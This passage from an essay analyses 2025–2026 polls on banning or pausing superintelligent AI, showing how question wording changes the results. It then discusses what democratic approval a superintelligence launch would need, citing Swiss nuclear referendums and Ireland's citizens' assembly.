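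People's opinions don't simply follow these interests. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) found that 73% of likely American voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Bostrom suggests that opinions and interests might differ because people have different beliefs about the risk, care about their grandchildren or future generations, or misjudge their own interests. The age pattern also changes with the question. Semafor reports that nearly half of Americans aged 18 to 29 think AI does more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten of all adults, and according to Gallup (2026), views of AI have worsened most among the young. A government can't tell from people's ages how they would vote.

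### What do people say they want?

Many polls have asked about stopping or slowing AI, and several had sponsors with a view on the matter. The Future of Life Institute commissioned one from Bryson Gillette and published the results as *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) in the same month as its Statement on Superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a newer survey by the same firm. Common Dreams covered a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, on the Sanders–Casar bill. Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* (2025) summarised a British survey by YouGov.

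| Source | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slashdot | 2,344 British adults, reported February 2025 | Ban developing "smarter-than-human" AI? | 60% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | When should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% only once proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% as quickly as possible |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 US likely voters, June 2026 | Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
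| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards? | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Common Dreams | Over 1,300 US likely voters, September 2026 | Permanent ban on superintelligence and temporary pause on advanced AI? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Mousicos | 1,000 US registered voters, September 2026 | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% opposed |

In the June 2026 poll, 63% supported the ban when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% did when the alternative was safety standards. Safety standards also beat no regulation, by 78% to 8%, so they would win a vote against either option. A majority can therefore support a ban when asked about it alone, even if most people would prefer something else. Some of the 68% who supported the Sanders–Casar bill may also have preferred another policy.

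But the 21% measures support for a ban on every system more powerful than existing ones, not just superintelligence, according to the exact wording in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). The competing option promised safeguards against bioweapons and against AI evading human control, so it sounded as if it would deal with the danger. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. A government that enforced this would be imposing a conditional ban on superintelligence. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so 82% is probably too high. The best reading is that most Americans want proof of control first, but don't want to halt all progress in AI to get it.

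Other polls fit this reading. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* in September 2026 was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The Associated Press poll in October found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards. In Britain, *2025 Poll Results* (2025) from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for restrictions, found 73% support for halting the "quick development" of superintelligence. That is more than the 60% who favoured a ban in the other British survey, perhaps because some people who want to stop quick development would accept slow development.

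The AI Policy Institute's questions about a ban do not mention lost cures, economic losses or competition with China. Hearing such arguments might change people's answers, though perhaps not by much. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that majorities in both parties were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but still favoured all five proposals for regulating AI. None of this shows how people would answer if told that a ten-year ban might lead to their parents' deaths.

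Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that eight in ten American voters wanted careful development but had little agreement on who should regulate it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people's first choice to determine the path of advanced AI was international scientific organisations, narrowly ahead of national government agencies and well ahead of AI companies. Scientists can advise on the danger, but they have no electoral mandate to decide how much of it others should accept.

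### The demand for "strong public buy-in"

The Statement on Superintelligence requires strong public support for ending the ban but not for starting it. A legislature could pass the ban by a single vote, and supporters of development might need a large public majority to lift it. If "strong" meant 60%, a minority of 41% could keep the ban in force.

Requiring broader agreement to launch superintelligence than to ban it is defensible to some extent, because a launch may be irreversible and a ban usually isn't. Many countries require more than a simple majority to change their constitutions for the same reason. But the higher the threshold for a launch, the longer a minority can deny dying people treatments that superintelligence might develop. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that 30% of Americans thought superhuman AI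 should never be developed. If they kept that view whatever the evidence, a threshold above 70% would make the ban permanent.

Current polls can't show whether the condition would be met. Pollsters are asking about a technology that nobody has shown to be safe, and many of the people who now say "not until it is proven safe" might support a launch if scientists proved it safe.

### Deciding without agreed probabilities

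Democracies have made such decisions before. In September 1990, about 55% of Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium on new nuclear reactors, and on the same day about 53% rejected giving up nuclear power altogether. In 2003, after the moratorium had expired, voters decided against renewing it, and in 2017 they approved a law that bans new reactors. They never agreed on the probability of a meltdown, but they could choose between a pause and a permanent end, and the losing side could campaign again.

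Companies should not be able to launch a superintelligence on their own authority, because they would be imposing a contested judgment on everyone. A legitimate decision would require at least that an elected body authorise the launch and publish the range of estimates it relied on, the total risk it was willing to accept and the number of deaths it expected from waiting. Citizens who rejected the decision would then know which assumption to challenge. This would meet the reasonable part of Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification without giving every skeptic or pessimist a veto.

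Voters and legislators would also need realistic options, including strict standards as well as a ban, because the June 2026 poll suggests that the options offered can decide the result. A citizens' assembly could help inform them. Before Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion, 99 randomly selected citizens spent several weekends hearing from experts and advocates, then made recommendations to parliament. A similar assembly on AI could hear from patients and young people as well as forecasters.

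A national vote would be enough for a national ban that expires on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Launching a superintelligence needs wider approval, because it would endanger people in every country and no later vote could undo it. There is no world electorate to give that approval, so the nearest substitute is an agreement among governments that represent most of humanity. Many of those governments are not democratic, and some would bargain for money or influence instead of safety. Their approval would be a poor substitute for the consent of the people they govern, but it would give far more of those at risk a voice than a decision by one company or country would.
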